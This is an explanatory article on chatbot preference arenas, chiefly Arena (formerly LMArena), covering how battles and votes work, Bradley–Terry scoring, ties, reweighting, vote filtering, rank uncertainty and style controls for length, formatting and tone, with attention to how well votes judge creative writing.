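# Chatbot preference arenas and how well they judge writing

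## What is a chatbot preference arena?

A chatbot preference arena is a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots' answers to the same request and vote for the one they prefer. The operator combines the votes to rank the AI models that wrote the answers. The largest and best known is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later took the name LMArena. Arena publishes a general ranking and one for creative writing, which readers could easily take to show which model writes best. How far the votes support that conclusion depends first on what voters see and do.

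### One battle, step by step

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. The visitor types any prompt, such as a tax question, a fault in some code or a request for a 300-word ghost story. The platform picks two models and sends the prompt to both. As Chen, Zheng and Zhu explain in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the two replies appear side by side as "Model A" and "Model B", and the visitor may continue the conversation with both before voting. To vote, the visitor presses one of four buttons, which pick A, pick B, declare a tie or reject both answers as bad. Picking A or B produces a decisive vote, meaning a vote for one model over the other. Arena added the "both are bad" button on 29 April 2023, in the site's first week of recorded battles.

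The models' names appear only after the vote. This order matters because a visitor who knew that one story came from a famous company's newest model might judge the company rather than the story. Arena's *FAQ* states that votes cast after the names are visible do not count towards the official rankings. Votes from the site's "Side by Side" mode, in which the visitor chooses the two models, do not count either.

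According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the same two models answer follow-up prompts until the visitor votes, and the visitor can then continue the conversation with a new pair. Both new models receive the winning answer from the previous round as context, or, after a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each receives the previous answer from its own side (LMArena, 2025). If the visitor with the ghost story now asks for a darker ending, two new models revise a draft that another model wrote. In data from mid-2025, the longest conversation had 118 votes, but about 70% of votes were the first in their conversation, so most votes were on answers that did not build on an earlier round.

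Arena pairs models partly at random. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires at least one model in every battle to be publicly available, and both to be public in at least a fifth of battles. In the others, one model may be an unreleased one that its maker is testing privately under a codename. Public models usually have equal chances of selection, though Arena may favour new or leading ones and then reweights the votes to compensate.

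In 2026, Arena added a second source of votes to its rankings. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company has since March turned 10% of ordinary one-to-one chats on the site into battles between two random models, and since 12 May it has counted the resulting votes. Visitors can skip these battles, and Arena discards the skips, so every remaining vote is a choice of A or B. These battles start mid-conversation, and their prompts tend to be longer, harder and more often about coding.

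### Why votes, and why comparisons

Before arenas, developers mostly compared chatbots on fixed tests with answer keys. Two standard tests were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A program can mark thousands of answers in minutes, but this works only when someone can write down the correct answer in advance, which is impossible for a ghost story, a letter of condolence or advice on a quarrel. NVIDIA, the chip maker, gives the same reason in the documentation for its arena software, which says that a person has to decide when there is no true answer to score against.

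Fixed tests also become less useful over time. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a profile of Arena for investors, recounts how the answers to common tests leaked into the text on which companies train their models, so a model could score well from memory. A visitor's own prompt, such as a request for a story about a launderette, is certainly harder to memorise than a published exam. LMArena put the share of new prompts at around 70% each month and concluded that no model could prepare for them. That conclusion is a little strong, given that the other 30% were not new.

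Arenas ask voters to compare two answers rather than give each a mark out of ten. To give a mark, a judge has to remember a standard, and standards vary, so one person's seven is another's five. Choosing between two answers on the same screen requires no such standard. Psychologists have studied this difference since the 1920s, and Chen and colleagues describe it in a small model. Suppose a voter perceives the two answers as having quality *x* and *y*, and has a threshold *r*, the quality an answer must reach to be acceptable. The voter presses "both are bad" when even the better answer falls short (max(*x*, *y*) < *r*). In a decisive vote, A wins when *x* > *y*, regardless of *r*. If the threshold rises as people get used to better chatbots, "both are bad" should become more common while the choice between A and B stays much the same. The second half of that prediction needed testing because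 it does not follow from the formulas alone, since a higher threshold also changes which battles end in a decisive vote.

Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all between models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. In fourteen pairs that met often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. The stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, whereas it would have drifted towards one half if voters had simply become careless. Individual voters also chose "both are bad" more often over time, although voters are identified only by network address, which several people can share.

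The average model on the site improved so much over those fifteen months that it would have won about 78% of the time against the average model from the first month. Yet voters rejected both answers in 20.6% of battles at the end of the period, slightly more than the 19.4% at its start, so marks based on satisfaction alone would have shown no improvement.

The evidence that comparisons are more consistent than marks is therefore good, at least for this site and period. But a crowd can consistently prefer the worse of two stories, so consistency alone doesn't make it a good judge. A comparison also doesn't record how good either story is. The better of two dull stories wins just as the better of two good ones does, and only the fourth button lets the voter object to both.

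### From research project to company

The research organisation LMSYS opened the site in spring 2023 and ran it in its early years. LMSYS (2023) released 33,000 conversations from the first three months, with the votes on them. By mid-August 2024 the public log held about 1.8 million battles. In April 2025 Arena announced that it had passed three million votes and had tested more than 400 public models and over 300 pre-release versions.

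The project became a company that same spring. According to Sacra, it raised $100 million in May 2025 at a valuation of $600 million, having earned nothing in its first two and a half years. On 16 September 2025 it launched its first commercial product, AI Evaluations, a service through which companies buy detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. In January 2026 investors put in another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, nearly triple the earlier figure, as Roof and Drew noted in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. On 28 January LMArena shortened its name to Arena.

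Arena's revenue grew quickly, and on 29 June 2026 the company announced an annualised rate of $100 million, which scales up recent income to a full year. The chief executive acknowledged that this income depends on how much customers consume and does not recur automatically, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. By then Arena also covered images, video and code, and it announced more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes across all its arenas. In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by the investment firms Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, according to HedgeCo.Net (2026) in *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*.

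Visitors get free use of models that would otherwise cost money. In return, Arena gets their votes and, according to its *How It Works*, collects their prompts and shares some of their feedback with model developers. Those developers are also among its paying customers, so Arena now sells services to firms whose products it ranks. This gives outsiders a reason to check the rules and the data, parts of which Arena publishes, though it does not by itself prove that the ranking is biased.

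### How a prompt becomes "Creative Writing"

Because visitors write their own prompts, a model's overall score mixes votes on recipes, proofs and poems. Arena therefore also sorts the prompts into categories, such as Creative Writing, and computes a separate ranking from the votes in each. A language model classifies each prompt as belonging to a category or not.

In 2025 the company replaced the model that did this work, Meta's Llama 3 70B, with DeepSeek-V3, and LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports how it compared them. Four larger models labelled a small set of prompts, and a prompt counted as creative writing if at least two of them agreed. Against those labels, DeepSeek-V3's precision was 0.876, so about one in eight of the prompts it called creative writing were mislabelled. Its recall was 0.856, so it missed about one in seven of the creative writing prompts. Its accuracy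 was 0.970, but a labeller that always answered "no" would have been right about 89% of the time, since the three figures together imply that only about 11% of the test prompts were creative writing.

These error rates are tolerable for a ranking based on many votes, but they don't show whether a novelist or a writing teacher would label the prompts the same way, since the reference labels also came from language models. The choice of labeller can matter a good deal. When DeepSeek-V3 became the labeller, the share of prompts in another category, instruction following, dropped sharply, and LMArena attributed most of the drop to the new labeller being stricter. In November 2025, the company added a second set of categories based on occupation, including "Writing, Literature, & Language", and launched Arena Expert, a ranking on unusually demanding prompts.

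The Creative Writing category describes the request. Whoever typed the prompt also votes on the replies, and Arena doesn't require them to have any experience of writing or even reading fiction. The company defends this openness on principle, arguing that the best evaluations draw on varied everyday experience rather than expert opinion alone.

On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 425 models in Creative Writing using 1,508,322 votes. That was about a sixth of the 9,241,799 votes for all text prompts, and about half as many as the 3,086,586 in "Software & IT Services". The total had grown by about 6,000 in two days.

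Individual models have far fewer votes than these totals suggest. In Arena's table of 3 March 2026, the ten leading models in Creative Writing had between 566 and 13,181 votes each, and the model in first place had 1,144. Arena lists a model only once it has at least 1,000 votes, but that threshold applies to the model's total votes, and three of the ten had fewer than 1,000 in this category. The category's total has nearly doubled since March, but the leaders have also changed. Two of the top four in November, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, had joined the text rankings only in the last week of September, so they had had about two months to collect votes.

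The Creative Writing ranking differs from the overall text ranking. On 22 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Creative Writing with a score of 1,525 but ranked eighth overall, where Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first. The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that infers each competitor's strength from wins and losses. On Arena's scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a battle. Claude Fable 5.2 led the runner-up in Creative Writing by four points, which gave it little better than an even chance of winning a battle between the two. Arena had shown the lead as nine points two days earlier.

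### Other arenas and other signals

Arena's competitors include SEAL Showdown, which the data-labelling company Scale AI launched in September 2025 and which ranks models separately for different regions, professions and age groups. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reported that its voters come from more than 100 countries and receive free access to expensive models instead of pay. Arena itself no longer relies on votes alone. Since 4 June 2026, its Agent Arena has ranked AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) partly by what happens during the work, such as whether the user downloads the resulting file, expresses disapproval or has to try again.

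## How do votes become a ranking?

The simplest ranking, by share of battles won, can mislead because a model's win rate depends on its opponents. Suppose model X wins 65 of 100 battles against a weak opponent, while model Y wins 50 of 100 against a strong one. Y may still be the better model. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that set out Arena's method, explained that the operators in its early design deliberately concentrated votes on pairs of similar strength, which are the hardest to separate. As a result, a strong model that mostly meets strong models and a weak one that mostly meets weak models may both win about half their battles.

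Arena has too few votes to avoid the problem by publishing a separate result for every pair. The 425 models in November's Creative Writing ranking form 90,100 pairs, so 1.5 million votes would average at most about 17 per pair. Arena therefore needs a way to estimate how model A would do against model C from A's results against B and B's against C.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each competitor a single number for its strength. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then

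P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

where e is about 2.718. Two equal models each have a probability of one half, and only the difference between the strengths matters. The odds that A beats B, meaning the chance of a win divided by the chance of a loss, are e^(*a* − *b*). Odds therefore multiply along a chain: the odds of A against C are the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C.

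Arena's scale comes from chess, and a 400-point lead on it means ten-to-one odds of winning. To convert a model's strength to this scale, Arena multiplies it by about 174 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10) and adds 1,000. Arena calls the conversion "purely cosmetic", since it doesn't change any predicted probability.

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, with no ties. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so A's lead is 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. If B beats C by the same margin, A leads C by about 141 points. The odds of A beating C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so A should win 2.25/3.25, or 69%, of votes against C, even though nobody has compared the two.

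We can compare X and Y with the same arithmetic. If X's weak opponent was C, X's 65% win rate puts it about 108 points above C. If Y's strong opponent was A, Y's 50% win rate puts it level with A, which is 141 points above C. Y is then about 33 points stronger than X, despite its lower win rate.

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested such chained predictions on 1.8 million Arena votes. For models from different developers, direct results matched the results implied through shared opponents almost exactly. The match was worse for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, compared with the 60.3% implied through shared opponents.

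### Fitting the scores to the votes

Real results rarely fit together as neatly as 60, 60 and 69. If A beat C in 80 of 100 votes instead, no three scores could reproduce all three results. Arena therefore chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, an approach called maximum likelihood. It does this with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting an outcome with two possible values.

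Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) describe the calculation in *VisionArena*, a study of battles about images. Each battle becomes a row of numbers, with +1 in the column of the first model, −1 in the column of the second and 0 in every other column. The outcome is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost. A program then adjusts the strengths to minimise the average penalty per vote. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the voter's choice. It is 0.11 for a result with a predicted probability of 90% and 2.30 for one with 10%, so surprising results move the strengths most.

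In the example, the best fit puts A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C. It predicts that A beats B 64 times and C 76 times, while the actual counts were 60 and 80. The two errors cancel, so A's predicted total of 140 wins equals its actual total. The totals match like this for every model at the best fit, which matters when the pool of models changes.

### Why Arena dropped Elo

Arena began with the Elo system from chess, which LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post that introduced the site, adopted because it could take in new results and new models easily. Elo uses the same formula for the chance of a win, but it changes the ratings after every game instead of fitting all the games together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the rule in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*:

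new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one battle can move a rating. Suppose K is 20 and both models start at 1,000. If A wins the first battle, it rises to 1,010 and B falls to 990. If B wins the next, A falls to 999.4 and B rises to 1,000.6. Each model has won once, but B is ahead because it won last.

This makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes over time, making recent games a better measure of it than old ones. A fixed version of a chatbot should not change, and Arena has the complete record of its battles. In December 2023, Arena explained that its Elo ratings had varied considerably and it had struggled to find a K that kept them stable while letting new models rise quickly. It had settled on shuffling the votes into 1,000 orders and combining the resulting ratings, which steadied the scores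 but made their margins of error too wide. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once solved both problems, because the order of the votes no longer mattered.

Outside evidence supports the change. In a study reported by the University of Michigan (2025), Elo rankings depended heavily on the settings that users chose, whereas the Bradley–Terry model had no such settings. When Tang and colleagues used four rating systems to predict the outcome of each Arena battle from earlier ones, Elo trailed the others by a median of 3.6 percentage points. Even so, people sometimes still call Arena's scores "Elo scores", as Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) note in *Leaderboard Hacking*.

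### Ties

The examples so far leave out ties, which made up 30–40% of the votes in the three Arena datasets that Tang and colleagues studied. The Bradley–Terry formula allows only a win or a loss, a limitation that *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) addresses. Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. *SciArena* (2025), which describes an arena for questions about scientific literature, gets the same effect by duplicating every vote and giving each side half of the tied votes.

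The Arena ranking code reproduced in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) treats "tie" and "both are bad" votes the same way. Calling two excellent stories a tie therefore has the same effect on the scores as marking two terrible ones "both are bad."

Ties also shrink the gaps between models, because each tie counts as half a win for both. If A and B tie 50 times in addition to A's 60 wins and 40 losses, A has the equivalent of 85 wins in 150 battles, and its lead falls from 70 points to 47. The score gap therefore predicts A's share of wins with ties counted as half, which is lower than its share of the decisive votes. The battles that Arena now inserts into ordinary chats have no ties, so the same two models would tend to show a wider gap there.

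Tang and colleagues doubt that a tie means the two models are equally good, which is the assumption behind counting it as half a win for each. They had GPT-4.1 grade the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, but how close the two models' ratings were made little difference. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings improved predictions in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and rating system, though for Bradley–Terry the average gain was only about 1%. Their version of Bradley–Terry also updated the ratings after each vote, so the result applies only indirectly to Arena's current method. The most subjective prompts led to fewer ties, possibly because creative tasks provoke stronger reactions. If so, ties pull the ratings together less in Creative Writing than in other categories.

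Another solution is to give a tie its own probability. Bakshi and colleagues fitted such a model, with a few extra terms for related chatbots. It predicted unseen votes better than plain Bradley–Terry, mostly because it modelled ties, but the leaderboard order hardly changed.

### Which pairs meet, and how much each vote counts

In their 2024 paper, Chiang and colleagues proposed choosing each pair of models according to how much one more vote on it would reduce the uncertainty. In a simulation based on real results, this method needed 4,400 votes to estimate the pairwise win rates to a given precision, compared with 6,800 for random pairing. The saving was small for the scores, which needed 16,400 votes instead of 17,200. Arena's current policy gives models closer to equal chances of being chosen, though it can still favour some.

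Either way, some pairs meet far more often than others, and this alone can change the scores. In the example where A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C 80% of the time, the gap between neighbours was 100 points with 100 votes on each pair. If A and C met 1,000 times instead, with the same 80% result, the gap would grow to 117 points because the fit would give more weight to the lopsided pair.

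Arena corrects for this by dividing the weight of each vote by the probability of its pair being chosen. If one pair is chosen ten times as often as another, each of its votes counts a tenth as much, which brings the gap in the example back to 100 points. In July 2025 Arena introduced an improved version that also compensates for new models, which have few votes, and for retired ones, which can't collect any more. However, a few votes on a rare pair can now carry great weight, and Arena reported wider margins of error and more ties in the ranking as a result.

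Arena states in its policy that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however it sets the chances of selection. That is reasonable for pairs that meet, but reweighting can't replace battles that never happen. A model that left the site in 2024 can never meet one that arrived in 2026, so the ranking compares them only through chains of intermediate opponents. Chiang and colleagues' statistical argument for their estimates of pairwise win rates requires every pair to have some chance of selection. The weighting also doesn't correct for differences in who voted on a pair or what they asked.

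### Which votes count

Arena discards some votes before it fits the scores, because a visitor can defeat the anonymity of a battle by asking a chatbot its name. At first, Arena searched conversations for keywords such as the names of models and companies. In July 2025 it added a language model to this filter to label prompts intended to reveal a model's identity. The label applied to less than 4% of votes.

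A second filter limits how many votes Arena keeps on each of the most frequent 0.5% of prompts. It removes about 10% of all votes and prevents a few stock requests from dominating the ranking. Other filters remove image requests sent to the text arena by mistake and the rare battles in which a model was paired with itself. In January 2026 Arena began applying its filters more consistently, which changed the rankings only slightly.

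Since September 2025 Arena has also removed votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns, whom it describes as voting arbitrarily rather than on the quality of the replies. Chiang and colleagues had earlier described a test for such users. It compares a person's votes with previous votes on the same pairs of models and calculates how unusual each vote was. It then combines these figures at five random points in the person's first 100 votes, so that users cannot time their behaviour to avoid detection. The researchers tried the test on 25 users they had picked by hand for repetitive or meaningless prompts, such as typing "hi" a hundred times, and on 25 ordinary users. At the stricter of two settings, it caught 13 of the first group and wrongly flagged one ordinary user.

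Such a test measures disagreement with earlier voters rather than carelessness, so it could in principle also flag as anomalous someone who read every story closely and consistently preferred the less popular model.

Arena corrects for some other distortions within the regression instead of deleting votes. In battles inserted into ordinary chats, it found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage when the earlier replies came from a model by the same company. Arena added a column to the data for each effect, so the regression estimates its size separately from the models' strengths. Style control, the adjustment for length and formatting, works the same way.

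In December 2025 LMArena released the program that performs these calculations as an open-source package called Arena-Rank, which it described as the code behind all its leaderboards. The package starts from a table of votes and doesn't include the software that prepares the data. The company also publishes only some of its votes. Outsiders can therefore check the method and reproduce a ranking from the released data, but they can't recompute the live leaderboard or check every decision to discard a vote.

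### How certain is a rank?

A's 60 wins in 100 votes could easily have been 55 or 65. The 95% confidence interval for its 70-point lead over B runs from about 1 point to 140, and intervals calculated this way contain the true lead 95% of the time. The chained prediction is even less certain, since A's 69% chance of beating C could be anywhere from 56% to 80%. Halving an interval takes four times as many votes. It would take about 29,000 direct votes between two models to show that a four-point lead, like the one at the top of Creative Writing in November, was more than chance, although results against shared opponents also help.

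Arena used to calculate its intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the recorded votes, fitting scores to each sample and seeing how much the scores vary. In July 2025 it switched to a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with far less computing. Chiang and colleagues point out that this type of formula remains valid in large samples even when the Bradley–Terry model is only approximately true. In that case, however, the interval measures the uncertainty about the best-fitting score, not how well a single score fits.

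Since November 2025 the leaderboard has shown a rank spread beside each rank. Arena defines a model's best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. The documentation for LMArena's *Arena-Rank* lists the ten leading models in a public set of votes from 2025. Applied to those ten alone, the definition gives these spreads for the top four:

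| Model | Score | 95% interval | Rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,124 | 1,118 to 1,131 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March preview) | 1,098 | 1,082 to 1,114 | 2 | 2 to 6 |
| Grok 4 | 1,093 | 1,078 to 1,108 | 3 | 2 to 8 |
| o3 | 1,079 | 1,073 to 1,086 | 4 | 2 to 9 |

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval lies entirely above Grok 4's, so Grok 4 can rank no higher than second. Seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, have intervals that extend above 1,078, the bottom of Grok 4's interval, so Grok 4 could rank as low as eighth.

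The rank spread is a rather cautious way to compare two particular models. The March preview leads o3 by 18 points, which is about 2.1 times the standard error of the difference if the errors in the two scores are independent. A difference that large would usually be significant in a direct test, but Arena treats models with overlapping spreads as tied. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) uses direct tests to build its rank intervals, counting how many models are significantly better or worse than a given one.

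The 95% intervals may be too narrow for the ranking as a whole. Each interval has a one in twenty chance of missing the model's true score, so in a ranking of 425 models, about 21 should miss. A model's rank also depends on every other model's score. Chiang and colleagues therefore argued that a formal guarantee for the ranking requires wider intervals that cover all the scores at once.

A ranking can also depend on a few particular votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) searches for the most influential votes, removes them and refits the scores to see whether the models at the top change. Removing very few votes can be enough to change them, which shows how small the gap between the leading models can be. Losing the same number of votes at random wouldn't necessarily have this effect, because the removed votes were chosen for their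 influence.

### What the score takes for granted

The score is based on the assumption that a model is equally strong against every opponent and on every prompt. A model that writes good sonnets but poor thrillers still gets a single score in Creative Writing, which depends on how many visitors ask for each.

The margins of error also assume that votes are independent, but one person can vote dozens of times, often in the same conversation, and bring the same taste to every vote. Bakshi and colleagues found that results varied more than they would if votes were independent and the formula exact. The excess variance was 71% in the votes up to August 2024 and 13% in a smaller set from 2025. Repeat voters may explain part of this excess, and errors in the formula another part. To the extent that repeat voters are responsible, the published margins of error are too small.

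Finally, the score assumes that the models and the mix of prompts and voters don't change. Arena met this problem as soon as it adopted the Bradley–Terry model. It had been counting two versions of GPT-4 as one, and when it separated them, the March 2023 version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152, which implies that the older version would beat the newer one 57% of the time. However, the March version had left the site before many of the newer models arrived, so Arena could not tell whether voters preferred it or whether the voters, prompts and opponents had changed in the meantime. Arena brought the March version back, and after 1,000 new votes it was still performing well. Few retired models are tested again in this way, and the mix has continued to change, for example when Arena began to count battles from ordinary chats.

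### A place in a pool

Arena scores have no natural zero or maximum, so a score of 1,525 in Creative Writing is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. Adding 500 points to every model's score would change no prediction, so the calculation has to fix the level by convention, for instance by setting one model's strength to zero. If every model became a better writer by the same amount, all the scores could stay the same.

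The order of two models can depend on which other models are in the pool. Fleisig and colleagues explain that a Bradley–Terry ranking behaves like a Borda count, an election method that scores candidates by how many rivals voters rank below them. When every pair of models has equal weight, the ranking orders models by their total wins against the pool. Suppose E beats D in 52 of 100 votes, so E ranks first when they are the only two models. Then F joins the pool and loses to D in 80 of 100 votes and to E in 70 of 100. D now has 48 + 80 = 128 wins and E has 52 + 70 = 122, so D moves ahead of E even though the votes between them have not changed.

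## What sways a voter besides the quality of the answer?

A Bradley–Terry score counts a vote the same whether the voter chose an answer because it was correct, long or shown on the left. Arena's researchers have studied this problem by comparing votes with the verdicts of more careful judges and by measuring which features besides quality correlate with winning.

### The case for the votes

Chiang and colleagues (2024) randomly selected 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models, and two weaker ones, Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They gave the prompts and answers to experts, all graduate students at Berkeley, without telling them which model wrote each answer. They asked the experts to check facts carefully with tools such as a search engine, which took three to five minutes per battle.

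The crowd's votes matched an expert's verdict in 73% to 83% of cases, and the researchers concluded that the votes were of decent quality. However, GPT-4-Turbo won most of these battles with both the crowd and the experts, so two people could often agree by chance. Against Llama 2 13B, for example, the crowd favoured it 81.2% of the time and the first expert 89.4%. If their choices had been unrelated, they would still have agreed in 74.6% of battles, both picking it in 72.6% and both rejecting it in 2.0%. The table compares the published figures with chance levels calculated this way, which are approximate because they assume that every verdict named a winner.

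| Judges compared | Llama 2 13B battles | By chance | GPT-3.5-Turbo battles | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd and first expert | 72.8% | 75% | 73.8% | 67% |
| Crowd and second expert | 77.8% | 73% | 83.1% | 71% |
| First and second expert | 89.8% | 79% | 79.4% | 76% |

The crowd was only moderately better than chance at matching an expert on a particular battle, and in one case no better. But it agreed with the experts on the overall result, putting GPT-4-Turbo far ahead of both rivals. The test is better evidence that many votes can tell a strong model from a weak one than that any single vote can be trusted.

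Chiang and colleagues attributed the gap between crowd and experts mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The experts disagreed with each other mostly because some prompts had no single right answer, which is always true of a request for a ghost story.

The models compared are long out of date, and the study didn't test literary taste. The researchers sorted Arena's prompts into 600 topics, and poetry made up 1.1% of them, so a random sample of 160 battles would contain about two requests for poems. They didn't report agreement separately for different kinds of prompt. Checking facts is also little help in judging a poem. Graduate students are not necessarily trained writers, and trained writers may prefer different prose from general readers.

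More recent work also suggests that voters overlook errors. On 14 July 2026 Arena launched an optional ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. To build it, Arena extracted over 1.3 million checkable claims from about 130,000 text battles and used AI search agents to estimate how likely each was to be true. About 87% were true, but models that voters preferred were only slightly more accurate than others. Arena notes that a long answer full of facts can win a vote by seeming comprehensive while also introducing errors. Arena doesn't check claims made in fiction, such as that a boy called Bob was born in a random Kansas town.

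### Length and formatting

Length is the strongest influence that arena operators have measured. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a competitor to Arena, compared answers by their length in tokens (words or pieces of words). An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival, or roughly 1,500 English words, won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

Those figures alone don't show that voters like length for its own sake, because better models might also write more. Arena's operators tried to separate the effect of length from that of quality by introducing style control in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024). They wanted to explain why GPT-4o mini, a small model, ranked so high and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their reputation suggested.

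Style control adds extra terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* + *g*₁*z*₁ + *g*₂*z*₂ + *g*₃*z*₃ + *g*₄*z*₄))

As before, *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two models. Each *z* measures how the two answers differ in one feature, and the matching *g* is the weight of that feature. The four features are length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases.

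LMSYS calculates each difference by subtracting B's figure from A's and dividing the result by the sum of the two. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60, or 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (20/1,020, or 0.02). LMSYS then normalises the results so that the weights are comparable.

The regression estimates the weights and the models' strengths together. Since each model has its own strength, the weight for length depends on how results between the same models change when one writes more than usual. If Claude does better against GPT-4o mini in battles where Claude's answer is relatively long, the weight for length goes up.

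In LMSYS's calculation, length had a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. These weights are on the same scale as the models' strengths, so they can be converted to points on Arena's scale. One unit of extra length (usually one standard deviation in this kind of calculation) is worth about 43 points, which raises a model's chance against an equally strong model from 50% to 56%. One unit of extra lists is worth about 5 points. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent appeal of lists came from the length of the answers that contained them.

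Suppose again that A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, a lead of 70 points, and that A's answers are one unit longer every time. With a weight of 0.249, length accounts for 43 of those points, so A's lead after adjusting for length is 27.

Style control changed the ranking considerably. These are some of the overall ranks in August 2024, before the adjustment and after adjusting for length, for formatting and for both:

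| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

The two small models fell and the two Claude models rose, which matched the reputations that had prompted the analysis. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second place to a tie for first, while GPT-4o mini dropped from fourth to eleventh. ChatGPT-4o stayed first in both rankings, so style alone could not explain its lead.

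Scale AI's own version of style control had similar effects a year later. Adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth, and adjusting for formatting moved OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth. OpenAI's model had often left out the codes for headings and bold type, so it had been losing votes partly because of how its text looked on the screen.

Scale AI also found that voters favoured answers that took longer to load, and suggests that people may associate a longer wait with more careful thought. But some slow models do reason for longer before they answer, so adjusting for loading time could penalise them for better work. When Scale AI adjusted for loading time alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 with extended reasoning fell from second to seventh.

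### Tone

Chatbots' answers had become noticeably more emotional by April 2025, when LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added tone and emoji to the list of features. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, labelled the tone of each reply on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. LMArena's example of a very positive reply calls a question about an actor's dog "very specific and delightful" and is full of emoji.

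Very positive and positive tones had positive weights in the regression (0.0285 and 0.0146), while neutral and negative tones had negative weights (−0.0258 and −0.0428). All four were less than a fifth the size of the weight for length (0.2381). Emoji had almost no effect of their own (−0.0039), so friendly wording seems to have mattered more than emoji.

Direct comparisons gave similar results, except that very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena thinks this reflects visitors who ask a chatbot to "roast" them and reward it for playing along. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral replies lost to every tone except negative. These win rates don't account for which models tended to use which tone, so the regression better estimates the size of the effect. After the adjustment, Grok 3 and an experimental version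 of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

The tone labels suit an assistant's replies better than a narrator's voice. LMArena defined "neutral" as calm and factual, and "negative" as slightly dismissive, critical or frustrated. A restrained ghost story might count as neutral and a bitter monologue as very negative, although each tone could be what the author intended.

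### When style is part of the writing

The advice in a tax answer is fairly easy to separate from its presentation. An editor could cut the headings and the cheerful opening without changing the advice, so a voter who chose the answer for those features would have made a kind of mistake. But in an essay or a poem, length, pace and tone are part of what the reader is judging, so an adjustment that removes their effect may remove merit along with bias.

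Suppose A writes better ghost stories than B because it gives each scene room to build, which also makes its stories longer. Voters prefer A in 60 of 100 battles. Style control would cut A's lead from 70 points to 27, as in the earlier calculation, even though the voters had judged well. It would make the same deduction if A had simply padded its stories with description, because the regression doesn't account for why voters preferred the longer story.

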